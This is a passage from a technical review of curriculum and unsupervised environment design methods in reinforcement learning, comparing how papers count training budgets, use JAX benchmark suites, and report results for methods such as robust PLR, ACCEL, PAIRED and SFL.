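The same selection rule can make training harder or easier, depending on which levels the generator usually draws. In *No Regrets*, the median success rate during SFL training was 0.99 on newly drawn levels and 0.61 on the levels SFL selected, so selection replaces levels the agent has mastered with harder ones. On Go1, most newly drawn terrain is too hard, so selection has to favor easier terrain.

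The control in *No Regrets* would therefore be DR on denser levels, rather than a control for the easy start on Go1. Rutherford and colleagues ran DR at one maximum density in each navigation task, so their results don't show how much a harder random distribution would reduce SFL's lead. The denser levels would also need a solvability check.

A defender of UED could object that choosing the distribution is the curriculum's job. If DR works only after a person has found the right difficulty, a method that works without that help is better, and uniform DR is the right baseline. This is a good argument for comparing robust PLR and SFL with uniform DR, because they start from the same full range. It doesn't apply to ACCEL on the quadrupeds, because a person supplied its easy generator. DR-mixed is a fairer baseline for ACCEL than uniform DR, because it uses the same knowledge (that flatter terrain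 is easier) and doesn't require anyone to pick a difficulty.

Experimenters could also tune DR's range of levels on separate validation levels. Trying five maximum difficulties with five seeds each would take 25 runs, or about 13 to 23 GPU-hours per quadruped. Reporting the trained DR agent's success rate on its own training distribution would take almost no extra compute. If that rate were near 0 or 1, readers would know that the baseline had spent most of its training on levels that were too hard or too easy to teach it much.

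## Unequal budgets of steps, updates and time

A comparison also needs a rule for when training stops. Whether the rule counts steps, updates or time matters because the methods use their steps differently. PAIRED, for example, trains a second agent that is not tested.

### Four budgets

Besides environment steps and PPO updates, an experimenter can hold wall-clock time or total compute equal. Wall-clock time is how long a run takes on particular hardware. Total compute is the work done by all the processors, usually measured in GPU-hours. The two differ when a run uses several processors. For example, splitting 32 mazes over two GPUs, as Jiang and colleagues did in one *minimax* experiment, can shorten a run without reducing its GPU-hours.

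For DR in the maze, every update uses 8,192 steps, so the usual run of 30,000 updates takes 245.76 million steps.

### What one update costs

Since only replayed batches update the agent in robust PLR, a replay rate of p means 1/p batches per update on average. At p = 0.5 that makes two, one for learning and one for scoring new levels. ACCEL also plays a batch of edited levels after each replay, so it needs

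$$\frac{1}{p} + 1$$

batches per update, or 2.25 at its usual replay rate of 0.8. At a rate of 0.5 the formula gives 3. This agrees with Rutherford and colleagues, who use that rate and state that robust PLR takes twice as many environment interactions as the ordinary methods and robust ACCEL three times as many.

Plain PLR learns from every batch, so it uses as many steps per update as DR. In PAIRED, the protagonist and the antagonist each play a batch for every protagonist update. The generator also takes up to 60 editing steps for each of 32 mazes, or up to 1,920 steps per update, which Coward and colleagues do not count.

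The table works out the consequences for the maze. The last column is a rough estimate from the running times in *JaxUED*.

| Method | Batches per update | Steps for 30,000 updates | Updates in 245.76 million steps | Updates in 1.5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR | 1 | 246 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Plain PLR | 1 | 246 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Robust PLR, replay rate 0.5 | 2 | 492 million | 15,000 | 22,500 |
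| ACCEL, replay rate 0.8 | 2.25 | 553 million | 13,333 | 21,000 |
| PAIRED | 2 | 492 million | 15,000 | 13,000 |

For the same 245.76 million steps, DR takes 1.5 hours and robust PLR takes 1.0. Half of robust PLR's batches are training batches, which should take 0.75 hours, so the other half, the scoring batches, take about 0.25. A scoring batch therefore takes about a third as long as a training batch, because it includes no network update. At the same rates, ACCEL should take 0.94 hours, and Coward and colleagues report 1.0.

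These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose robust PLR solves 60% of the test mazes after 15,000 updates and 70% after 30,000, while DR solves 65% after 30,000. At equal steps, robust PLR has made only 15,000 updates when DR has made 30,000, and it scores five points lower. At equal updates, it scores five points higher. At equal time, it gets about 22,500 updates, and the two would probably tie.

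### What counts as an update

Jiang and colleagues stop every *minimax* run after 30,000 PPO updates. Coward and colleagues instead fix the number of environment steps, which they consider a fairer comparison. They call playing one batch an "update-cycle", whether or not the network changes afterwards, so 30,000 update-cycles of robust PLR contain about 15,000 actual updates.

Coward and colleagues also note two inconsistencies in how earlier implementations counted steps. For PAIRED, those implementations counted the protagonist's steps but not the antagonist's. To compare their own PAIRED with the published scores, they gave it twice their normal step budget. Jiang and colleagues list the running time of PAIRED in dcd as 426 hours, which Coward and colleagues halve to 213 to allow for the doubled steps.

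The other inconsistency is that earlier implementations of ACCEL combined a replayed batch and the edited batch that followed it into one cycle, so ACCEL used more steps than DR or PLR. At a replay rate of 0.8, 80% of cycles contain two batches and the rest contain one, for an average of 1.8. A run of 30,000 cycles takes 442 million steps and makes 24,000 actual updates, while a run of 30,000 actual updates takes 553 million steps.

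The running times for dcd suggest whether its ACCEL results count actual updates or bundled cycles. Jiang and colleagues report 63 hours for DR, 119 for robust PLR and 104 for ACCEL, all for "30k PPO updates". Robust PLR's extra 56 hours over DR make sense if it played 30,000 scoring batches on top of 30,000 training batches. At those rates, ACCEL would take about 133 hours for 30,000 actual updates and 106 hours for 30,000 bundled cycles. The reported time fits the bundled count, so ACCEL may have had a fifth fewer updates than robust PLR, although both are labelled "30k PPO updates". Smaller edited batches would also explain ACCEL's reported time. For *minimax*'s own ACCEL, the same calculation gives 4.9 hours for actual updates and 3.9 for bundled cycles, and the measured time of about 4.3 hours fits neither well.

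The step budget affects how to interpret the finding in *JaxUED* that DR competes with the curricula. Robust PLR made about half as many updates in *JaxUED* as DR did, and about half as many as robust PLR made in *minimax*, if *minimax* counts actual updates. This could explain why robust PLR scored slightly lower in *JaxUED* than in *minimax*, but not why DR scored so much higher, because DR had 30,000 updates and 245.76 million steps in both libraries. ACCEL's small lead over DR may come from its extra steps, and might well have disappeared with only 13,333 updates.

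### When extra steps are nearly free

If SFL's search for learnable levels plays N levels for L steps each, once every T updates, and each training batch has B steps, SFL needs

$$B + \frac{N L}{T}$$

steps per update. In Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues use B = 65,536, N = 25,000, L = 2,000 and T = 100. That comes to 565,536 steps per update, 8.6 times as many as DR. An equal-step rule would have cut SFL from 4,500 updates to about 520.

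The paper uses different rules in different domains. The step ratios below come from its listed settings. For XLand-Minigrid, the ratio holds if SFL rebuilds its buffer every four "meta-steps" of 128 updates each.

| Domain | Budget held equal | SFL's steps per update, relative to DR | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-robot JaxNav | Computing time | 2.5 | SFL 46 minutes, ACCEL 42, before matching |
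| Multi-robot JaxNav | PPO updates | 2.5 | SFL 25.2 hours, ACCEL 18.3 |
| Minigrid | PPO updates | 8.6 | SFL 28.5 minutes, DR 28.2 |
| XLand-Minigrid | Computing time | 2.5 | SFL and PLR 4.9 hours, after matching |

They justify this by saying that simulation is fast in JAX. The simulator can run up to 25,000 mazes in parallel in about the same time as a few hundred, and scoring requires no gradients. Their timings support this. In Minigrid, SFL runs 50 million scoring steps in 2.2 seconds, while the 6.6 million training steps between two searches take 35 seconds. A training step therefore takes about 120 times as long as a scoring step.

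Even within one simulator, the time a step takes depends on how the program runs it. In single-robot JaxNav, robust PLR plays about 295 million more steps than DR and takes 42 minutes longer, while SFL plays about 450 million more and takes only 4 minutes longer. This is probably because SFL scores thousands of levels at once, while robust PLR plays its scoring batches 256 levels at a time. Better code could remove much of robust PLR's disadvantage. The parallel version in *minimax*, which plays new and replayed levels together, takes about as long as DR for the same number of updates.

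Extra computing time does not explain SFL's lead over the robust methods in JaxNav, since robust PLR ran for 84 minutes and robust ACCEL for 98, about twice as long as SFL.

The comparison is weakest in multi-robot JaxNav, where Rutherford and colleagues match updates instead of time even though SFL takes 38% longer than ACCEL. They ran these experiments on several types of GPU, which would have made it harder to match training time. In the time ACCEL took, SFL would have completed about 16,600 updates instead of 22,850. The paper plots scores throughout training, so readers can roughly check the effect by comparing SFL's score 72% of the way through its run with ACCEL's final score.

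Matching methods on time is also difficult in practice, because the budget depends on details unrelated to the curriculum, such as logging. In single-robot JaxNav, SFL was about 9% slower than ACCEL without logging and 6% slower with it. Rutherford and colleagues used the figure with logging and gave SFL 6% fewer steps.

How fast rollouts run depends on the simulator, so the argument doesn't carry over to slow simulators. In dcd, a scoring batch took almost 90% as long as a training batch. At that ratio, SFL with its Minigrid settings would take nearly eight times as long as DR. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that anyone implementing SFL has to consider its extra rollouts.

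### Steps and time on the quadrupeds

Gilewicz and colleagues give every method the same number of environment steps, including those used only for scoring. On Go1, ACCEL trains on 786 million of its 1 billion steps. It scores edited terrains in the iterations that would otherwise score new ones, so it plays about 1.25 batches for each training batch, compared with 2.25 in the maze. Robust PLR has the same 1.25 ratio at the same replay rate of 0.8. Many edited terrains never get a score, because each scoring iteration covers only the edits from the most recent replay.

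Each update follows 20 steps by each of 8,192 simulated robots, so DR makes about 6,100 updates on Go1 and ACCEL about 4,800. Robust PLR also makes about a fifth fewer updates than DR in roughly the same running time, so its 11-point lead on Go1's random terrain at difficulty 0.25 is more convincing.

The antagonist's steps don't count towards PAIRED's budget. PAIRED and its variants simulate 2 billion steps on Go1 and take 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the other methods. The extra simulation doesn't change the ranking where PAIRED loses despite it, as it does to robust PLR on every robot except Spot.

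On Spot, PAIRED+BiBC leads on every set of levels, so the uncounted steps matter more. The tested agent is the protagonist, which imitates the antagonist and so benefits from steps that the budget leaves out. But extra training might not have helped the other methods catch up, because Gilewicz and colleagues report that learning on Spot plateaus early. Running the best of the other methods for 2 billion steps would show whether extra training closes the gap.

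### Larger batches

The number of updates is also a poor measure of training when batch sizes differ. Jiang and colleagues trained DR, PAIRED and the parallel versions of robust PLR and ACCEL with between 32 and 2,048 simulator copies. With larger batches, agents generally reached a given solve rate on three validation mazes in fewer updates but needed more environment steps. The usual explanation is that a larger batch makes each update less noisy, but doubling the batch less than doubles the progress per update.

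If doubling the batch size cuts the required updates by a third, the total number of steps rises by a third (2 × 2/3 = 4/3). The larger batch then looks better to an experimenter who counts updates but worse to one who counts steps.

The number of copies in *minimax* varies enough to obscure most differences between curricula. With 2,048 copies, one update follows 524,288 steps, so 30,000 updates would take 15.7 billion steps, 64 times the usual maze budget. Within the usual budget, the same batch size would allow only 469 updates. Jiang and colleagues found that 2,048 copies gave significantly better results on the test mazes than 32, independent of any change to the curriculum. A new method that uses a larger batch could therefore appear to have better levels.

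Updates also differ in how much learning they do. PPO passes over a batch several times (epochs) and may split it into smaller parts (minibatches), changing the network once per part on each pass.

| Setting | Steps per PPO update | Network changes per update | Updates by DR | Total network changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes in *minimax* and *JaxUED* | 8,192 | 5 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
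| Minigrid in *No Regrets* | 65,536 | 16 | 4,500 | 72,000 |
| Single-robot JaxNav | 131,072 | 16 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| Go1 quadruped | 163,840 | 128 | about 6,100 | about 780,000 |

The Minigrid runs in *No Regrets*, by Rutherford and colleagues, have 15% as many updates as a *JaxUED* maze run but 20% more training steps. Comparing the two by updates alone would greatly understate how much the *No Regrets* agents trained. Equal updates are a meaningful budget only when all the methods use the same batch size and the same numbers of epochs and minibatches.

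### Rankings that depend on when training stops

The length of the budget matters as well as its unit. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising after 1 billion steps, so Gilewicz and colleagues say that their rankings hold at this budget and not at convergence. A method that learns quickly from easy terrain may lead at 1 billion steps and later fall behind one that trained on harder terrain and needed more time to learn from it. DR on the full range of terrain had poor final scores on these two robots, but we can't tell from them whether it would improve considerably with more training.

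Small gaps between methods on Go1 deserve particular caution. Terrain-CL leads ACCEL by 0.7 points on the structured suite, but it trained on all of its steps, while ACCEL trained on only 79% of its own. The curves were still rising, so an equal number of updates could easily have put ACCEL ahead.

On W01-TEK, nearly every method levels off within about 100 million of its 300 million steps, so losing a fifth of the updates to scoring would hardly change those results. Checking whether the curves have flattened is a quick way to tell how much a budget mismatch matters, although a flat curve can also mean that the agent is stuck, as on Go2.

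### Matching the budget to the claim

If simulation or data collection is expensive, steps are the right unit. The count should then include scoring steps and the antagonist's steps, since they add to the expense too. For a robot that practises on physical terrain, the expense of five thousand trial runs can't be ignored.

Comparing methods at equal updates is a good way to test the narrower claim that a curriculum chooses better levels to learn from. It separates the quality of the levels from the computation needed to find them, which helps explain why a method works. It doesn't show that the method is worth using, because DR could learn from the extra steps that robust PLR uses for scoring, and the comparison leaves out that further learning.

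Someone choosing a method for a particular simulator and machine mostly cares about time. Total compute is a fairer measure when methods use different numbers of processors, since otherwise a method can win by using more GPUs. Both measures depend on how efficient the code is as well as how good the curriculum is, so faster code can change a result.

A win is most persuasive under the budget that least favours the winner. For robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL, that is usually equal steps, with all scoring steps counted. If one of these methods wins at equal steps, it has done so with fewer updates than DR and would probably keep its lead with more. A win at equal updates doesn't imply a win at equal steps, so SFL, which leads in Minigrid at equal updates and nearly equal time, might not win at equal steps.

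Papers should therefore plot test scores against at least two budgets, normally steps and either updates or time. This often needs no new runs, because the experimenter can use the training log to convert one axis to the other. But the runs must be long enough to overlap on both axes. For example, DR would have to run for 67,500 updates to match the 553 million steps that ACCEL uses in 30,000 updates.

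Coward and colleagues and Rutherford and colleagues both lower the learning rate during training, so an agent taken from the middle of a long run has not had the small final updates it would get in a shorter one. Its score probably understates what a run planned for that budget would achieve. Training separate agents for each budget avoids this problem. At the speed of *JaxUED*, ten DR runs of 30,000 updates and ten of 67,500 would take about 49 GPU-hours in total.

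## Shared benchmark suites in JAX

More seeds, wider searches and larger worst-case tests take more computing time. In dcd, the PyTorch code from 2021, a single maze run took between two and a half days and two and a half weeks. JAX libraries cut this to hours. They also give researchers a common set of simulators, levels and reference methods, which removes some of the differences between papers.

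### What JAX changes

In the older code, CPU processes run the simulators while a GPU runs the network, so data must pass between them at every step. In JAX, a programmer writes the simulator as array operations, just as neural networks are written. A maze is a grid of numbers, and a move is arithmetic on that grid. JAX can turn a function written for one maze into one that handles thousands at once. It can also compile a whole training iteration, from playing the levels to the PPO update, into a single GPU program.

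Jiang and colleagues measured how many environment steps per second the original MiniGrid maze and the *minimax* version can run.

| Simulator copies | MiniGrid | *minimax* maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 32 | 12,000 | 76,000 |
| 256 | 16,000 | 582,000 |
| 1,024 | 16,000 | 2 million |

With one copy, JAX brings little benefit. The large gains come from running many copies, because the original simulator gets no faster beyond 256.

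A faster simulator explains only part of the shorter training time. A DR run of 245.76 million steps with 32 copies needs about 5.7 hours of simulation at MiniGrid's speed and 0.9 hours at the speed of the *minimax* maze. That saves less than 5 hours, but the total training time falls from 63 hours to 3. Most of the saving must come from running the network, updating it and transferring data more efficiently.

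| Method | One run in dcd (hours) | One run in *minimax* (hours) | Ten runs in dcd | Ten runs in *minimax* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR | 63 | 3 | 630 | 30 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 7 | 4,260 | 70 |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 5 | 1,190 | 50 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 4 | 1,040 | 40 |
| All four | 712 | 19 | 7,120 | 190 |

*JaxUED* reports 1.0 to 1.7 hours per run, but Coward and colleagues used a different GPU and say their comparison with dcd is not entirely fair.

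These speeds make much larger experiments practical. Jiang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.03 for robust PLR and 0.05 for ACCEL, so detecting a true gap of 0.02 between them would require about 67 runs of each. Those runs would take about 600 GPU-hours in *minimax*, or three days on an eight-GPU server, compared with about 15,000 hours in dcd.

Testing also becomes faster. Ranking 10,000 mazes with ten episodes each takes up to 25 million steps per agent. At the speeds in the first table, the simulation alone would take 26 minutes in MiniGrid and about 13 seconds in the *minimax* maze. For 40 trained agents, it would take 17 hours in MiniGrid and 8 minutes in *minimax*.

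Training several seeds in parallel inside one compiled JAX program can undo part of the speed gain for replay methods, because the seeds may need different operations at the same moment. One run of robust PLR may be scoring new levels while another trains on replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that the compiler can then no longer branch efficiently. If it computes both operations for every run and discards one, robust PLR at a replay rate of 0.5 does roughly twice the necessary work. DR has no such branch, so a comparison by running time would favour it for a reason unrelated to the levels.

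### Six suites side by side

The table compares six suites. The entries for XLand-Minigrid and Craftax describe how Monette and colleagues used them, since other people built those simulators. NCC is Monette and colleagues' own method.

| Suite | Task | What varies between levels | Test levels | Methods compared | Statistics reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *minimax* | Maze | Walls, goal and start | Mazes from earlier papers | DR, PAIRED, robust PLR, ACCEL and parallel variants | Mean and standard deviation |
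| *JaxUED* | Maze | Walls, goal and start | Mazes generated with *minimax* | DR, PAIRED, PLR, robust PLR, ACCEL | IQM with the range over seeds, and mean with standard deviation |
| *No Regrets* code (JaxNav) | Robot navigation | Obstacles, starts and goals | Worst random levels and hand-designed levels | DR, PLR, robust PLR, ACCEL, SFL | Mean, standard error and CVaR |
| XLand-Minigrid | Grid world with changing rules | Rules and goal | Evaluation set and worst cases | DR, PLR, SFL, NCC | Mean, standard error and CVaR |
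| Craftax | Survival and crafting game | Random seed of the world | New worlds from the training distribution | DR, PLR, SFL, NCC | Mean, standard error and CVaR |
| Quadruped benchmark | Walking | Eight terrain parameters | Random and structured terrain | Fourteen curricula | Mean, standard deviation and top groups |

Monette and colleagues cite results from Kinetix, a suite of physics-based control tasks, as evidence that domain randomization (DR) does well in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones.

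Craftax is also complex, but the evidence there is mixed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* compared PLR, SFL, DR and an agent trained without a curriculum, using the same learning algorithm and 2 billion environment steps for each. The agent without a curriculum had the highest mean return, at 41.59. The test worlds came from its training distribution, an advantage that DR usually lacks on hand-designed mazes. Whether a curriculum helps therefore depends on how the training levels relate to the test levels, as well as on the environment's complexity.

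### What a shared suite settles

Two papers that use the same version of a suite have the same simulator, reward and observations. If they also use its test levels, one paper's labyrinth is no harder than the other's. Reference code gives researchers a baseline to compare new methods against, and anyone can read the code to see how that baseline works.

Most reinforcement-learning simulators have a reset command that starts a new episode and silently picks its level. Coward and colleagues left that command out of *JaxUED*, so researchers have to pass in a level and explicitly specify where levels come from. *JaxUED* also has separate wrappers for repeating a level after an episode and for drawing a new one, so the difference between its DR and PLR is visible in the code.

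Researchers can use the same simulator and still tune their methods differently. Monette and colleagues took their Minigrid environment from *JaxUED* and most of their settings from earlier papers. As a result, NCC and SFL ran with different values for eight of the ten PPO settings listed for both. NCC takes one gradient step per update at a learning rate of 0.001, while SFL, DR and PLR take 16 at 0.00025. NCC also uses a different optimiser. Its clear lead on the worst Minigrid levels may therefore be partly due to PPO settings, but the comparison can't show how much.

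Shared suites also don't fix the compute budget. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL took 9.3 hours in the same study, NCC with learnability 3.5 hours and DR 2.7 hours. NCC won in far less time than SFL, which makes its win more convincing. In Minigrid, NCC was slower than SFL, taking about an hour on a newer GPU compared with 28 minutes.

In those timings, DR took 43 minutes in Minigrid, about 50% longer than SFL on the same type of GPU, even though SFL does everything DR does and also searches for levels. In *No Regrets*, the two methods took almost the same time. The DR and SFL runs must have differed in code, logging or length, so even a shared environment doesn't ensure that baselines are run under the same conditions.

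Papers that use the same suite can still report different statistics. *JaxUED* plots interquartile means (IQMs). Monette and colleagues used its Minigrid code but plotted means and standard errors "for consistency", in a plot style recommended by Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed the IQM.

### Shared bugs

When many papers use one codebase, an error in it affects all of them in the same direction. More seeds don't help, because every seed runs the same faulty code. If a bug lowers robust PLR's solve rate by 0.05, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate that is 0.05 too low.

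In the acknowledgements of *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues thank Michael Beukman and Alexander Rutherford for finding "important bugs in the initial release", but they don't describe the bugs or say which results were affected. Robust PLR's solve rate is 0.70 in one version of the paper and 0.82 in another, while DR's is 0.55 in both. An error in the replay code could explain this, since DR doesn't use a replay buffer, but so could new settings or different test mazes. A paper that compares itself with *minimax* should at least name the version.

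Beukman and Rutherford later worked on *No Regrets*, and Beukman co-wrote *JaxUED*. People who build on a library or write a competing one read its code more closely than people who only run it.

Independent implementations are the best protection against implementation errors, because they are less likely to share the same ones. If the whole field had used *minimax*, researchers would have mistaken its score of 0.55 for what DR can achieve, since only *JaxUED* showed that DR can reach 0.69.

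The existing libraries are only partly independent. Coward and colleagues say that dcd and *minimax* heavily influenced their work, and they generate their test mazes with *minimax*. Monette and colleagues use the *JaxUED* maze, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adapts baseline code from Monette and colleagues. An error in the earlier code could therefore affect several papers that appear to confirm one another.

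A suite could include a few saved agents with known scores and small levels on which a person can work out the correct regret or learnability by hand. Anyone who changes the code could rerun these tests in minutes, which would catch many errors.

### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when most methods score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If the best existing method solves a share s of levels and a new one fails half as often, the new method leads by (1 − s)/2. This lead is 0.10 when s = 0.80 and 0.01 when s = 0.98. Even if the standard deviation between runs falls from 0.05 to 0.02 as s rises, detecting the lead takes about 64 runs per method at s = 0.98, compared with about 4 at s = 0.80.

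Monette and colleagues left out single-robot JaxNav because of saturation and multi-robot JaxNav because it adds optimisation problems of its own. Saving computing time for tests that can separate methods is sensible, but in *No Regrets*, only mean performance on single-robot JaxNav was saturated, and SFL had a clear lead on the worst levels. Leaving it out removed one of SFL's strongest domains from a comparison that SFL lost elsewhere. Running only the worst-case test would have shown whether NCC can match SFL there.

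Minigrid is also nearly saturated. Monette and colleagues report that the learning curves overlap so much that they used a bar chart instead. They found their largest improvement in XLand-Minigrid, which they describe as less saturated. Reported gains grow when researchers move to the environments with the most room for improvement, even if the methods are no better, because easier benchmarks had limited the size of any gain.

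A benchmark can also be too hard in its late stages but still useful for comparing methods in its early ones. In Craftax, the baselines in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* never defeat a gnome warrior, an enemy on one of the deeper floors, and the best of them reaches that floor in 9% of episodes. They still differ in mean return because the game also rewards early steps such as gathering resources. A single average can therefore hide a lack of progress in the late game. The paper avoids this by reporting success on individual achievements.

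Benchmark suites with adjustable difficulty stay useful longer because researchers can raise the wall limit or the terrain difficulty once agents master the current setting. Scores from different settings aren't comparable, so researchers also have to evaluate the older agents at the new setting, which is only possible if the trained networks are public.

### Tasks outside the suites

Moving a task to JAX means rewriting it, which is much easier for some tasks than others. Grid worlds suit JAX because every maze has the same array size and every copy of the environment runs the same instructions. Even in grid worlds, ordinary operations may need a different algorithm. Jiang and colleagues, for example, find shortest paths inside the compiled program with a method based on matrix multiplication that computes the distance between every pair of cells.

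Commercial simulators, games without open code and physical robots can't move to JAX. Other tasks could, but someone has to rewrite them. The car-racing test from the 2021 replay paper, with its 20 Formula One circuits, isn't in any of the six suites.

Fast simulation also changes which methods look good. In the Minigrid runs of Monette and colleagues, SFL runs the agent through 20,000 mazes before each rebuild of its buffer, which takes only seconds in JAX. If researchers develop methods only where such searches are this fast, they have little reason to look for ones that need few trials.

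*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) studies the opposite case, where a teacher can set only a limited number of training levels. Its method, SHED, trains a teacher network that sees the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and chooses the next training level. The teacher also learns from synthetic records of student progress, produced by a generative model, so that SHED needs to train fewer students. Li and colleagues test SHED on a maze and on two tasks absent from the six suites, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. A JAX suite could represent this setting too, but only if papers counted levels or steps instead of time.

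### Five recent papers

Simulation that needs little compute makes careful comparisons possible, but researchers may use the saved compute for something else. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 that compare UED methods with DR give some idea of current practice. They are a convenience sample, two come from Imperial College London, and one reuses code from another, so they don't represent the field. The first table shows what each paper tests on and what it holds equal.

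| Paper | Test levels | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monette and colleagues | Minigrid, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax evaluation levels, plus the worst cases in each | Not equal time: runs differ up to 3.4-fold within one environment |
| *Beyond Fixed Tasks* | 150 hand-designed problems, plus the worst cases among random problems | No matching rule in the main text |
| *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* | 1,024 new Craftax worlds | 2 billion environment steps |
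| Li and colleagues | Random levels, the same for every method | Limited number of training levels |
| Gilewicz and colleagues | Random terrain at graded difficulty and seven structured families | 300 million or 1 billion environment steps |

Two of the five papers, one by Monette and colleagues and the other *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, use the worst-case test from *No Regrets*. The test needs no new levels, and JAX makes it fast to run.

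The budgets have less in common, and each omits something. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* proposes DiCode, in which a large language model writes training levels as Python programs. The budget of 2 billion steps counts training steps in these levels but not the computation used by the 235-billion-parameter model that writes them. The paper also notes that SFL gets fewer network updates from the same number of steps.

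SHED's budget leaves out the training of earlier students. The teacher learns by training one student after another, and the limit on levels applies to each student separately. Li and colleagues argue that this initial training is spread across later students. That is reasonable for someone who trains many agents, but someone who needs only one would have to train all the others first.

SHED's test levels also suit its training objective. Its teacher is rewarded for the student's total improvement on random evaluation levels, minus a penalty for uneven progress, and the test levels are also random. ACCEL and PAIRED instead favor training levels with high estimated regret. A worst-case test would show whether SHED's advantage holds on the measure they are designed to improve.

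The choice of random baseline changes the conclusions of two of the papers. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* pairs mazes with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When the program draws the maze and the instruction independently, only 2.7% of pairs have a solution, so DR solved almost nothing there. When the program uses only objects present in the maze, 83.4% of pairs have a solution, and DR reaches about 92% on the hand-designed problems, level with the curricula. The paper reports both results, which show that the curricula's advantage comes from filtering out impossible problems.

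Two of the Craftax baselines compared with DiCode train on random worlds. The one called DR follows the usual Craftax procedure of drawing a set of worlds and reusing it for a while before drawing another. The agent with no curriculum gets a new world in every episode. DiCode's mean return of 48.55 is 17% higher than that of the agent with no curriculum. A paper that compared DiCode only with DR would have reported a larger improvement.

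DiCode's levels can also change the rules of the game and the agent's starting equipment, whereas PLR and SFL can only choose among ordinary worlds. When the language model could set only the goal, the return fell to 42.82, close to that of the agent with no curriculum. The 17% gain therefore comes mostly from a wider range of levels, and it isn't evidence that DiCode chooses better among the same levels.

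The second table covers seeds, tuning and statistics in the four papers other than Li and colleagues'.

| Paper | Seeds | Tuning | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monette and colleagues | 10 | Mostly settings from earlier papers, different for each method | Mean and standard error; CVaR |
| *Beyond Fixed Tasks* | 5 | No rule in the main text | IQM with 95% intervals; CVaR |
| *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* | 8, or 5 for variants of DiCode | One shared learning algorithm | Mean and standard error |
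| Gilewicz and colleagues | 5 | One PPO set-up for all methods | Mean, standard deviation and top groups |

Faster code has not led to more seeds in these papers. The 2020 PAIRED paper used five, the 2021 replay paper used ten, and the recent papers use five to ten. The time saved seems to have gone into harder environments and more methods. A Craftax run in Monette and colleagues' study takes 3.4 to 5.6 hours, about as long as a *minimax* maze run, and the quadruped study trained 350 agents.

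Using few seeds does little harm when the differences are large. DiCode leads the best baseline by 7 points, and its standard error is 0.49. The number of seeds matters more for smaller differences, such as those between language models. The paper states that DiCode's curriculum improves steadily with the size of the language model, with returns of 44.38, 45.88 and 48.55 for three models. The improvement from the middle model to the largest is clear, but the improvement from the smallest to the middle could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10 by a Welch test on the rounded scores).

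Tuning is the least documented of the choices, and none of the four main texts gives the number of settings tried for each method. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* shows how much one setting can matter. Its ACCEL makes 7 to 10 edits to each problem, and performance falls by about 40% when it makes only one. *minimax* and *JaxUED* both use 20 edits in their mazes. A researcher who keeps a default number of edits in a new environment could easily end up with a much weaker ACCEL baseline, and readers could not tell.

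The variety of summary statistics would be the easiest problem to fix. A suite could supply an evaluation script that saves the result of every episode, labelled by run and level. Ten runs of four methods, with two passes of ten episodes on each of 10,000 levels, produce 8 million successes and failures, which fit in 1 megabyte at one bit each. From this file, a reader could compute the mean, the IQM and the worst-case score on fresh episodes, and check whether one bad run or a few unusual levels determined the ranking.
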